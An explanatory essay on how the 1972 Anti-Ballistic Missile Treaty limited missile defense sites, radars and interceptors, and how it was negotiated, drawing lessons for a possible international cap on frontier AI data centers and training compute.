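# The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defense sites, and whether AI data centers could be capped the same way

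## Missile defenses, AI data centers and the idea of limiting sites

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defenses against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each country could still keep missile defenses in two small areas, and after 1974 in only one. Each used satellites and other remote sensors, rather than inspectors, to check that the other complied.

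Some people who worry about artificial intelligence now ask whether governments could borrow that arrangement. Developers train the most capable AI models in very large buildings full of specialized chips. If limiting the number of sites could hold back missile defense, perhaps limiting the number of these buildings could hold back AI. Judging the comparison requires knowing what the treaty limited and why two hostile governments wanted that limit.

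### What an ABM system consists of

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that carries one or more nuclear warheads through space to another continent in about half an hour. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy those warheads on the way. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system by its function, as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then lists the components in use at the time: interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars.

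The American design of the late 1960s had two kinds of radar, two kinds of interceptor and a set of computers, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973). The long-range Perimeter Acquisition Radar would detect incoming objects, and the computers would work out their paths. Spartan, a long-range interceptor, would then try to destroy them at altitudes of up to 100 miles. The Missile Site Radar would track whatever got past, and Sprint, a very fast short-range interceptor, would try to destroy it inside the atmosphere. The second attempt came this late because air resistance would by then have stripped away decoys and other lightweight objects, leaving the real warheads exposed, as Spinardi (2010) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

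Every step in this sequence depended on the radars. Older radars scan the sky by moving their antennas. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with thousands of small antenna elements, and it steers its beam electronically by shifting the timing of the signal from one element to the next, so the beam can jump between targets almost instantly. Spinardi notes that these radars were less vulnerable than mechanical ones and could handle many more objects, which mattered because a serious attack would include many warheads mixed with decoys.

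The large radars were also slow to build. A factory can turn out interceptors in batches, and a launcher is a fairly simple structure, but each large radar was a single massive building with its own power supply and computers. At the American site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, contractors broke ground on April 6, 1970, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *SRMSC Construction / Engineering*. Photographs in *Safeguard Construction Gallery 2* show workers placing reinforcing steel for an outside wall of the long-range radar's building that October. A picture dated August 21, 1972, almost three months after the treaty's signing, shows the radar's face still without antenna elements. The Missile Site Radar, about 25 miles away, needed more than 20,000 of these elements, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard Missile Site Radar Facility*. The Army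 did not declare the whole system operational until September 28, 1975, nearly five and a half years after groundbreaking, though Spinardi says the program ran reasonably smoothly on budget and schedule.

The Soviet experience was similar. The main tracking radar for the defense of Moscow, which Western analysts called Dog House, stood about 30 miles southwest of the city. The CIA's *Status of the Soviet ABM Program* said the radar could be operational in 1967, but in mid-1968 the agency believed that Soviet engineers were still checking out part of it.

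The slow construction of radars gave rivals warning, because a country that wanted a nationwide defense would have to start building them years in advance, in the open. When the Department of State (1972) sent the treaty to Nixon, it gave radars as its example of what could provide a "base" for nationwide defense, including radars built for another purpose.

### Why each side feared the other's defense

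By the late 1960s, each superpower relied on its ability to strike back to deter a nuclear attack. The reasoning was that neither would attack first, because enough of the victim's missiles would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. A missile shield, though defensive, could threaten the other side because it would remove this deterrent if it could stop the surviving missiles.

Suppose country A has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and country B could destroy 900 of them in a surprise attack. A could still retaliate with 100 warheads, which deters B from attacking. Now suppose B builds a nationwide defense that can stop 80 warheads. It would make little difference against A's full force of 1,000, but it would stop all but 20 of the 100 that survived a surprise attack. B's leaders may have no intention of attacking, but A's planners cannot count on that, so they build enough missiles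 for 100 warheads to get through again. Since only one missile in ten would survive a surprise attack, A needs 800 more missiles to have 80 more warheads left to retaliate with.

A cheaper way is to put two warheads on each missile A already has. The 100 surviving missiles then carry 200 warheads, and 120 get past the defense. Engineers had this technology ready by the end of the 1960s. It was called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, and it let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. B now faces twice as many warheads and has a reason to build more defenses, which gives A a reason to add more warheads.

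Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave the official American statement of this logic at a congressional briefing on June 15, 1972. He said that limiting ABM defenses would remove one area of dangerous competition and that it "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), which quotes the briefing, explains that nationwide defenses on both sides would create pressure for more missiles and more MIRVs, which would in turn create pressure for more ABM sites. The treaty's preamble contains the same claim in diplomatic language.

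Kissinger had not always argued this way. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He accepted that defenses weaken the other side's retaliation, but at that point he considered this an advantage. The Soviet position also changed. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the two countries should limit defenses to prevent an arms race. Burr recounts that by the first round of talks in late 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was worried that ABM systems were destabilizing.

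McNamara also objected to the cost of missile defense. Pentagon comparisons suggested that civil defense, or helping American missiles get past Soviet defenses, would save more American lives per dollar than interceptors would.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2020), an American think tank, lists Kissinger's sentence among several "confident predictions" that defenses would drive an arms race and that restraint would calm one. Skeptics of this argument have a point about restraint, since both countries kept adding offensive warheads after 1972. Supporters of the treaty reply that the buildup would have been larger without it, which is plausible but impossible to check. There is better evidence that defenses provoke a response. Soviet ABM work in the 1960s was a significant factor in the American decision to develop MIRVs, even though the Soviet system never came close to nationwide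 coverage.

### What each side was building in 1969

When the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki in November 1969, the American system was mostly a plan. President Lyndon Johnson had approved a thin defense in 1967, mainly against a future Chinese missile force. Many of its bases were to be near big cities, and people protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment at different sites. Safeguard was to have up to 12 sites. Four would be close to fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, and would have both Spartan and Sprint. Most of the other eight would have only Spartan, enough to cover the whole country against a small attack or an accidental launch. The first phase comprised two sites, at Grand Forks and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana,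 at an estimated $2.1 billion. It barely survived the Senate, where Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie in a key vote in August 1969. When the talks opened, the Army had a prototype radar on a Pacific atoll but had not started construction at either site.

The Soviet Union had begun building a modest system around Moscow in 1962 or 1963. In *Recent Developments in the Moscow ABM System* (1968), a memorandum later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the CIA reported that early evidence had pointed to 128 launchers at 16 sites. Soviet builders had since abandoned half of the sites, leaving eight with 64 launchers, and the agency expected the whole system to be working by mid-1970. Its interceptor, known in the West as Galosh, carried a warhead of several megatons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM)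 System* (2002), the system was designed to counter an attack by only six to eight ICBMs, an assumption that was reasonable in 1959 but far too low a decade later. The CIA thought that even the original 128 launchers could not have coped with a determined American attack. Neither country, then, had anything close to a national defense when the talks began. Each had more reason to fear what the other might build next, whether the ten further sites in the American plan or a better Soviet system in more places.

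### The same idea applied to AI data centers

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer uses computers to run the model on enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, to improve its answers. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, or to run it after training. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

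An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of AI chips and the electricity supply, cooling and networking they need.

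The compute that goes into a training run is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Running 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand chips would get there in 50 days. The total does not depend on how many buildings house the chips, but the number of buildings matters in practice because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they sit close together. This is why AI data centers can be very large fixed facilities, and why they are compared with ABM radars.

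The ABM Treaty combined a site cap, which limits how many places may hold the controlled thing, with a capacity cap, which limits how much of it each place may hold. Each country could have two areas, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. Either cap alone would have been weak. With only the site cap, a country could have put thousands of interceptors in its two areas. If the treaty had capped only capacity, the United States could have built all 12 Safeguard sites, with 1,200 interceptors across the country, and then added many more.

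A missile interceptor protects only the area within its reach, so a Sprint missile guarding silos in North Dakota cannot protect Boston. Covering the country took many sites, so a limit on sites was very nearly a limit on coverage. A data center has no comparable radius, because a developer can train a model in one place and then copy it to any other. A cap of two sites would allow a country to have two campuses of a million chips each but not 20 campuses of 10,000 chips each, although the first arrangement has ten times as many chips.

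A site cap also needs a rule for what counts as one site. The CIA described the Moscow system as eight launch sites, while the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the same 64 launchers as four sites. The treaty's negotiators avoided this kind of dispute by defining a deployment area as a circle with a 150-kilometer radius, however many launch sites lay inside it. A circle of that size around Washington, D.C., would include the data centers of northern Virginia, one of the largest concentrations in the world, and they would all count as one site.

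## What the 1972 treaty allowed in each deployment area

Article III of the ABM Treaty bans all deployment of ABM systems and their components except in two deployment areas, one centered on the national capital and the other containing ICBM silos, the underground shafts that hold the missiles. Because the ban is general, it covers any third site.

The Soviet Union had already started building around its capital, and the United States had started at the Grand Forks missile field. Neither had begun work on the other kind of area, according to the State Department's (1972) article-by-article analysis of the treaty. Both areas had the same rules for interceptors and launchers but very different rules for radars.

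| | Capital area | Missile-field area |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 150 km | 150 km |
| Launchers | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| Interceptors at launch sites | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| Where ABM radars could stand | inside six circles, each up to 3 km across | anywhere in the area |
| Number of ABM radars | no limit | 2 large phased-array radars and up to 18 smaller ones |
| Strength of ABM radars | no limit | 2 comparable to the large radars at Grand Forks, the rest weaker than the weaker of those |

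Under Article II, the limit of 100 launchers included those under construction, in testing, under repair or mothballed, as well as working ones. The State Department's analysis adds launchers used for training. A country therefore could not keep 100 launchers on duty and another 50 in reserve. The limit on interceptors was looser, because it covered only missiles "at launch sites". Spare missiles in a factory or depot did not count, so it was important to stop crews from reloading quickly.

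### Six small circles for the capital's radars

A deployment area with a radius of 150 kilometers covers about 70,700 square kilometers, roughly the size of the Republic of Ireland. A radar circle 3 kilometers across covers about 7 square kilometers, so all six cover about 42. Around Moscow, Soviet engineers could put launchers anywhere in the deployment area, but they had to fit every new ABM radar into 0.06 percent of it.

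The treaty set no limit on the number of radars inside the circles, but in practice the circles' small size largely limited it. In a May 1972 briefing paper for Nixon, the National Security Council staff estimated that each circle could hold about one large radar or a few smaller ones. The rule was also simple to apply, because a phased-array ABM radar outside the circles was a violation whatever its power. The one exception was for the older, mechanically steered ABM radars already working around Moscow. The Soviet Union could keep those where they were under the first of the seven Agreed Statements, which the heads of the two delegations initialed on the day of the signing.

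American officials had argued about these circles for months. The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes* (1971), written for the government's working group on verification, records their positions. The representative of the Secretary of Defense's office called the radar network "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems". Radars took years to build, so a country that already had them across its territory could add interceptors and launchers and have a national defense before its rival could respond. Arms control specialists call this "breakout".

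American officials also wanted the Moscow radars to be easy to destroy. The State Department's representative pointed out that if the Soviet Union had three complexes of long-range radars, their coverage would barely overlap, so American missiles could open a gap by destroying just one. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency likewise wanted few complexes, to keep the Moscow system vulnerable and prevent a thick regional defense.

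The representatives disagreed about how to do this. The State Department's representative would have let the Soviet Union build only the radars that a 100-launcher system needed. The Defense Secretary's office preferred a low number of complexes but would accept up to about six if the negotiators needed a concession. Nixon took a similar position in March 1972 in *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, telling the American delegation to start at four complexes and letting its chairman, Gerard Smith, go to six. Smith could also accept the Soviet proposal of a 150-kilometer radius, although the Americans had been working with 100 kilometers around Moscow. The treaty contains both concessions, so the limit of six looks more like the top of a negotiating range than the result of a calculation.

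### Measuring radars at the missile fields

Nixon instructed Smith to seek the same kind of circles at the missile fields. If the Soviet delegation kept refusing, Smith was to explore limits on the number and strength of radars instead. The treaty used limits of this second kind.

Limiting strength required a measure that both sides could use. They chose what the treaty calls a radar's potential:

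radar potential = average emitted power in watts × antenna area in square meters

A radar that emits an average of 300,000 watts through a 10-square-meter antenna has a potential of three million, as does one that emits 30,000 watts through 100 square meters. The formula multiplies power by antenna area because power determines how much energy the radar sends out, and area determines how much of the faint echo it collects. For a radar that must search a given part of the sky in a given time, detection range grows with the fourth root of the potential, so doubling the range takes 16 times the potential. At a fixed range, 16 times the potential lets the radar search 16 times as much sky in the same time.

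The treaty allowed two large phased-array radars "comparable in potential" to those that either side had operating or under construction at a missile field when the treaty was signed. Only two radars fit that description, the long-range Perimeter Acquisition Radar and the weaker Missile Site Radar, both at Grand Forks. The other 18 radars the treaty allowed each had to have less potential than the Missile Site Radar. The Agreed Statements therefore set that radar's potential at an official value of three million, though the National Security Council staff put the real value just below that.

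A radar this powerful is large. The history *Missile Site Radar* describes a partly underground building 230 feet square and 123 feet high, with sloping concrete walls four feet thick. It has four antenna faces, each about 13 feet in diameter and 12 square meters in area. An antenna of that size would need an average power of roughly 240,000 watts to reach a potential of three million watt-square meters.

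Nixon had wanted a tighter limit. His March instructions proposed capping the potential of each radar at a missile field at one million, except for the four large American radars then planned for Grand Forks and Malmstrom. The final treaty allowed each of the 18 smaller radars almost three times that potential.

### The three-million line outside the deployment areas

The same number applied to radars built for purposes other than missile defense. In July 1971 the United States proposed that neither country build a non-ABM phased-array radar with a potential above one million unless the other agreed. The proposal covered radars for air defense or air traffic control, which the State Department noted could also serve an ABM system.

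By spring 1972, the American delegation had raised its proposed ceiling to the strength of the Missile Site Radar, with exceptions for tracking objects in space and verifying treaties. According to the National Security Council staff's paper, the Soviets seemed to accept this on April 22. About a week later, Soviet officials reported a "small problem". They said they had believed the radar's potential was 50 million, which was 15 to 20 times the true figure.

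A radar's search range grows with the fourth root of its potential, so a radar with a potential of 50 million can search about twice as far as one with a potential of three million. At the same distance, it can cover about 17 times as much sky. The staff called the Soviet figure "so high as to be almost meaningless" and warned that adopting it would implicitly approve every radar below it.

The staff also doubted the explanation, because Americans had told at least two Soviet officials the correct figure in January. They could not tell whether the Soviet government had changed its mind or had planned from the start to look cooperative and then claim a misunderstanding. This is only the American account, and an honest mistake is possible, since the number described a classified American radar that Soviet engineers could not measure. The staff were prepared to replace the numerical limit with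 a general ban on large radars except for agreed purposes.

Agreed Statement F bans phased-array radars with a potential above three million watt-square meters, except in the permitted deployment areas, on test ranges, as early-warning radars, for tracking objects in outer space, or for verification. The Americans got the numerical limit they wanted, but the exceptions depended partly on a radar's purpose. Purpose is harder to establish than size, and the two governments later disputed the purpose of a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

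A limit on AI data centers would also need a measure that both sides can calculate, with an agreed value for a reference machine. The radar limit needed both, and even with its short formula, one side could claim to have misunderstood the reference value by a factor of more than 15.

### Keeping the two areas apart

Agreed Statement C required the centers of a country's two deployment areas to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometers, so their edges were at least 1,000 kilometers apart. Without this rule, a country could have placed the areas side by side and combined their 200 interceptors into a single defense of a whole region. According to an introduction to the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, the purpose was to prevent an effective regional defense or the beginnings of a national one.

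The United States easily met this rule, since Grand Forks is about 1,900 kilometers from Washington. The Soviet Union had missile fields across much of its territory, including the densely populated west. American officials feared that defending silos there would also protect nearby cities, so they wanted the Soviet site to be east of the Ural Mountains, where few people lived. The National Security Council staff considered this reasonable because all six fields of the SS-9, the largest Soviet ICBM, were already east of the Urals.

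Brezhnev had said that his government would tell the Americans the location, but Soviet negotiators would not specify it. The staff planned to withhold final agreement on radars until they did. On May 19, a week before the signing, the location was still unsettled. Kissinger (1972) cabled Smith that Moscow had complained about the delegation's slow pace and had listed the location among the unresolved issues. Nixon wanted to finish quickly, but Kissinger wrote that on the location "we cannot, of course, yield".

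The signed documents do not mention the Urals, but the area within 1,300 kilometers of Moscow includes most of European Russia and reaches roughly as far as those mountains. The distance rule therefore gave the Americans most of what they wanted without making the Soviet government name a missile field. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the collection of texts that accompanied the treaty, includes an American declaration that the U.S. missile-field area would be centered on the Grand Forks silos, but no matching Soviet declaration.

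### Closing the ways around the cap

Article V bans ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, because a limit on locations works only if the equipment stays put. A launcher on a truck could leave its permitted area overnight, and weapons in orbit would pass over the whole country. The ban also covers development and testing, so that neither side could have a finished mobile system ready to deploy. In May 1971 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that it read "mobile" to include any launcher or radar not of a "permanent fixed" type. The Soviet delegation did not confirm a common understanding until April 1972.

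Other rules limited the firepower of the 100 permitted launchers. Article V banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading launchers rapidly. Agreed Statement E banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Without that ban, 100 interceptors carrying three such warheads each could have attacked 300 targets.

Air defenses were harder to limit because both countries had surface-to-air missiles for shooting down aircraft, and the Soviet Union could have tried to upgrade its own to hit ballistic missile warheads too. Article VI prohibited giving such missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and prohibited testing them "in an ABM mode". The testing rule was more practical because a rival can observe a test more easily than it can judge a missile's capabilities.

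The treaty did not define an ABM test. On April 7, 1972, the American delegation gave its own examples. A missile would count as ABM-tested if it flew against a target on the path of a strategic ballistic missile, or flew too high to be intercepting aircraft. A radar would count if it measured a cooperating target vehicle reentering the atmosphere on such a path. This unilateral statement did not bind the Soviet Union. The two governments agreed on interpretations in 1978 and 1985.

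Early-warning radars needed different treatment because any radar good at detecting incoming missiles has some of the abilities of an ABM radar. Both sides wanted them because they reduce the danger of a surprise attack. Article VI requires new ones to be placed along the country's borders, facing outward, but does not limit their strength. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them down toward cities behind it. According to the State Department's analysis, the rule also effectively barred new early-warning radars in third countries, while leaving existing ones alone. The United States had also declared in 1970 that placing more surface-to-air missiles around the Soviet early-warning radars known as Hen House would be inconsistent with an agreement. That declaration was unilateral as well, and in his March instructions Nixon told the delegation that it need say no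 more on the subject.

The treaty also covered deployment abroad and new technology. Under Article IX, neither country could deploy ABM systems abroad or transfer them to other states, and Agreed Statement G extended the transfer ban to blueprints prepared for building them. Agreed Statement D dealt with ABM systems "based on other physical principles", which would include lasers used in place of interceptors. If such systems appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them and amend the treaty. The State Department told Nixon that the treaty would not permit their deployment in the meantime, though it would allow new devices that assisted an ABM system without replacing one of its main components.

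Article IV exempted test ranges from the limits of Article III but allowed each country no more than 15 test launchers in total.

Article VIII required each country to destroy or dismantle anything beyond the limits, under procedures the two would agree on. In 1972 this applied only to the unfinished American site at Malmstrom, because the United States could have only one missile-field area and had chosen Grand Forks. The Soviet Union had nothing to remove, since its Moscow system had 64 launchers and could add 36 more before reaching the limit.

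### What the limits left free

Neither Article III nor the agreed statements limited an interceptor's speed or range, or the power of its single warhead. Radars inside the six circles in each capital's deployment area could be of any power. Laboratory research remained legal because Article V's bans began at the development stage. The treaty also did not limit an ABM system's computers, although the American design depended on them.

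Article VII also lets each country modernize and replace its ABM systems and their components, within the limits set by the other articles. A country could replace an old launcher with a better one, or install a phased-array radar in place of a mechanically steered one inside a permitted circle. The Soviet Union used this right around Moscow. In a later report, the CIA described new launch complexes, launchers in underground silos and a large new ABM radar there, and judged that together they would improve the defense against ballistic missiles.

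The other limits contained the effect of these improvements, because each deployment area could still have only 100 interceptors, and even a much better interceptor could attack only one warhead. AI chips have no similar limit on how much each can compute. If an agreement capped the number of data centers, or even the number of chips in each, but copied Article VII, owners could increase the compute at every permitted site by replacing their chips with faster ones, without breaking either cap.

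## How two sites were agreed and then became one

Between April 1970 and April 1972, American and Soviet negotiators went through at least nine proposals for the number of areas each country could defend. They started with one each and ended with two each, and in 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut the number back to one. Burr traces the main offers through declassified American records:

| Date | Proposed by | American sites | Soviet sites |
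|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Washington | Moscow |
| August 1970 | United States | none | none |
| March 1971 | United States | four missile fields | Moscow |
| July 1971 | United States | Washington or three missile fields | Moscow or three missile fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Washington or two missile fields | Moscow or two missile fields |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |
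| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and two missile fields |
| Mid-April 1972 | United States | one missile field, plus Washington or another missile field | one missile field, plus Moscow or another missile field |
| April 22, 1972 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |

### The capital-only offer

The April 1970 offer to limit missile defenses to the two capitals suited the Soviet Union, which already had a system around Moscow. The United States had none around Washington, and that same month contractors broke ground at Grand Forks, a site the deal would have ruled out.

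Burr calls the origins of the offer "murky" but thinks Kissinger made the choice and may have expected a refusal. In January Kissinger had told Nixon that the Soviet government probably wanted a limited system that could stop attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." If Soviet negotiators rejected a defense of capitals alone, the White House could go back to Congress with a stronger case for Safeguard. It needed a stronger case because by 1970, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, Congress would pay for only a few sites to protect Minuteman missiles.

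The Soviet delegation showed interest instead. By the end of April, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff were worried that news of this would leak and have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress". Members who already disliked the cost of a nationwide system would be even less willing to pay if they knew the Soviet Union would accept the smallest system on offer. Sonnenfeldt expected the Soviets to back out before long, but in August they firmly repeated their acceptance. The Americans also offered a complete ban on ABM systems that month, hoping to interest the Soviets in a wider agreement on nuclear weapons.

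The White House then spent more than a year retreating from its own proposal. In its May 1972 paper for Nixon, the National Security Council staff explained that a single site at Washington would have meant tearing down Grand Forks, "while the Soviets merely kept their existing site in Moscow". The same imbalance existed when the United States made the offer, but Grand Forks was then barely a construction site, and every month of building made the offer more expensive to honor.

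### Asking for more missile fields

Even inside the government, the military case for more missile-field sites was weak. In January 1971 Sonnenfeldt and his colleague K. Wayne Smith reported an estimate that, against the worst Soviet threat analysts foresaw for 1979, a four-site Safeguard would save about 10 more Minuteman missiles than no defense, out of a force of 1,054 American ICBMs. They also said that a capital-only agreement would give the White House a "plausible rationale" for abandoning the four sites.

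Nixon, however, wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers in March 1971 that he wanted the American negotiating position to match the budget requests before Congress, which included an optional fourth site. He feared that senators who had supported Safeguard would turn against the talks if an agreement threatened sites they had voted for. His delegation therefore proposed allowing four American sites at missile fields and one Soviet site at Moscow. Nixon knew his negotiators thought this had no chance, but he hoped it would at least make the Soviets worry that Safeguard could grow into a nationwide defense.

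Gerard Smith presented the offer on March 26. The Soviet delegates thought it absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to the capital-only solution, on which there was already "substantial agreement". Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force on the American delegation, argued that the Soviets would probably accept two Safeguard sites if the Americans pushed (K. Wayne Smith, *Harold Brown on SALT*, 1971). The Soviets did not accept two sites that August or the following April.

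Meanwhile Kissinger was negotiating privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In May 1971 he got the Soviets to stop treating the capital-only arrangement as settled. This freed the Americans to ask for three missile-field sites in July and two in August.

On August 30, Brown asked Kissinger whether he would consider a deal that gave each side two sites protecting populations. Kissinger was furious that anyone on the delegation was thinking about it. Later in the conversation, according to Burr's account of the record, he admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said he was demanding them anyway because the administration had asked Congress for them and because the demand put pressure on the Soviets to negotiate. He could not explain the 1970 offer either, telling Brown, "I often make mistakes but usually I know why afterward."

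In May 1972 Kissinger's office made a different, official case for Grand Forks in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972). The site would cover some ICBMs, some bombers and two major command centers, complicate an attacker's planning, and give the Army operating experience that a test range could not. These were talking points for defending a finished agreement, so the private admission is probably a better guide to what Kissinger believed in 1971. That admission also fits the estimate of 10 missiles saved. Even so, a site with little military value could be useful in the talks if the Soviets would give something up to limit it, and Kissinger's office conceded in the notes that the four-site plan tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip".

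### Settling on two

Soviet negotiators also asked for missile-field sites. They said that if the Americans protected their ICBMs, the Soviet Union must have an equal right to protect its own. They then argued that equality meant protecting equal numbers of missiles. One American field held about 150 ICBMs and Soviet fields were smaller, so the negotiators claimed the right to two or three missile-field sites if the United States had one.

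The National Security Council staff called this argument "specious", because the strength of a defense depends on its interceptors and radars rather than on how many silos it protects. The Soviets were right that a single site would cover fewer of their missiles. But if each site had 100 interceptors, as the treaty later allowed, three Soviet fields would have had 300 interceptors against 100 in North Dakota. The Soviet proposal to double the radius of a deployment area from 75 to 150 kilometers was a better answer to the problem of small fields, because it made the area four times as large and let more silos fit inside.

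The compromise on numbers came out of a conversation in April 1972, on a flight back to Helsinki after the two delegations had gone cross-country skiing in Lapland. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, discussed the remaining disputes with Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet Foreign Ministry and Nikolai Kishilov. Kishilov said that the American demand for two missile fields was a major obstacle, and that if the United States wanted another site, it should be Washington. Garthoff replied that he could personally imagine one capital and one missile field for each side.

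About a week later, on April 22, Brezhnev read this arrangement aloud to Kissinger at a secret meeting in Moscow and called it a "reflection of your proposal to us". The Soviets had treated Garthoff's personal view as an official American initiative. Kissinger, visibly irritated, joked that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation, but he accepted the numbers. The staff paper for Nixon describes the arrangement as Brezhnev's own proposal and a Soviet retreat. Brezhnev had dropped the claim to extra missile fields, although an American had suggested the terms.

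The Soviets had already supported these terms, one capital and one missile field each, in September 1971, when the American position was still one or the other. Kissinger had told Brown that he would not approve more than one Soviet site. The difference by April 1972 was a trade over submarines. The Americans wanted the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons to cover submarine-launched missiles, which the Soviets wanted to leave out. Early in 1972 the Americans told Dobrynin that they could be more flexible on ABM sites if his government gave way on submarines. At the April meetings Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 950 missiles on modern Soviet submarines along with the two-site formula.

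Before he left for Moscow, Kissinger had foreseen that accepting it would require the United States to stop work at Malmstrom in return for a right to defend Washington, and that Congress might never pay for a Washington site.

### The sites neither country built

Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that the treaty left the country with a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". In its briefing notes, the office answered that the Washington system would protect against small or accidental attacks and give leaders more time to decide. Because the system would reuse many components intended for Malmstrom, it would cost only about $100 million more than finishing the Malmstrom site.

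Walter Slocombe of the National Security Council staff had made similar arguments in January 1970. He had also warned that Congress might refuse to fund the site, that it would not cover the more populated areas farther north, and that Safeguard's components might not be good enough. Other officials, including some at the Pentagon, doubted that the system would give leaders useful extra time and thought it had little military value for its high cost.

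The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2 on August 3, 1972, as the Army historian Lang (2017) recounts in *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The two opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, thought it immoral to give up an available means of defending the population. Most other senators did not want even the defense the treaty still allowed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the administration favored a Washington site, but Congress and much of the public opposed it. The administration "quietly dropped its support", and Congress appropriated no money for the site.

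The Soviet Union did not build its missile-field site either. Burr writes that the Soviets were not interested in one, though they had spent months demanding the right to two or three. The most likely explanation is that they cared more about having the same rights as the United States than about the site. This is an inference from American records and the fact that the site was never built, since the documents Burr collected contain no such explanation from the Soviet government.

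Negotiators had anticipated this. In April 1972 the Soviets proposed that both countries postpone their additional sites for three to five years. Gerard Smith supported the idea, but the Pentagon objected and the treaty did not include it.

### The 1974 protocol

On July 3, 1974, at another Moscow summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol limiting each country to one area "at any one time" (*Protocol to the Treaty*, 1974, Federation of American Scientists copy). The United States gave up its right to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union gave up its right to defend a missile field. The rules for what each area could contain didn't change, so the number of interceptors each country could have at its launch sites fell from 200 to 100.

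Each country kept the right to change its mind once. The United States could remove its system at Grand Forks and build one around Washington, and the Soviet Union could replace its Moscow system with one at a missile field. The protocol attached several conditions:

- A country had to give notice before it began construction in the new area.
- It could give notice only in a year when the two governments were due to review the treaty. The first ran from October 3, 1977, to October 2, 1978, and the others followed at five-year intervals.
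- It had to dismantle or destroy the old system under procedures agreed in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private US-Soviet body that dealt with questions about the treaty.

In its report to the president, the State Department (1974) added that the dismantling had to take "the shortest possible agreed period of time". It also confirmed that the treaty's minimum distance from Moscow would apply to any new Soviet area.

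These conditions made a swap safe for the other side, which would have warning from the start, but unattractive to the country making it. A government could not keep its old defense working while it built a new one, because it would then have had ABM components in two areas. Grand Forks took more than five years to build, so a country that moved its system might have gone without any missile defense for about that long, and it could not move back.

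Nixon resigned in August, so Gerald Ford sent the protocol to the Senate. In his message of September 19, he described the new limit as "consistent with the current level of deployment" (Ford, 1974). According to the State Department's report, neither country had deployed anything in its other permitted area, so neither had to close or dismantle a site to comply.

The protocol therefore mostly recorded choices that both sides had already made. In the United States, Congress had made that choice against the administration's wishes. The protocol still had some effect, because the 1972 treaty would have allowed a later president or Congress to revive the Washington site, or a later Soviet leader to start building at a missile field. Either project would have added large radars, and Ford and the State Department both argued that the protocol reinforced the treaty's ban on a base for nationwide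 defense. But the protocol is weak evidence that rivals will give up sites they want to keep, which a cap on AI data centers might require.

### Ten months at Grand Forks

The American government was already planning to scale back its one remaining site when Nixon signed the protocol. In the summer of 1973, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told the Army to plan for reduced operations at Grand Forks during fiscal year 1977, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*. Until then the Army would run the site at full strength, mainly to learn how to install, test and operate such a system.

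The complex began operating in April 1975. Crews finished bringing in the nuclear warheads on August 23, and by September 18 they had installed all 100 interceptors, 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints. Running the complex took 450 soldiers, 170 Army civilians and 1,300 contractors. Clio, a website about historic places, puts the cost of the system at almost $6 billion. That is far above the 1969 estimate of $2.1 billion for two sites, but the program ran close to budget, so the higher figure probably includes the cost of developing Safeguard as a whole.

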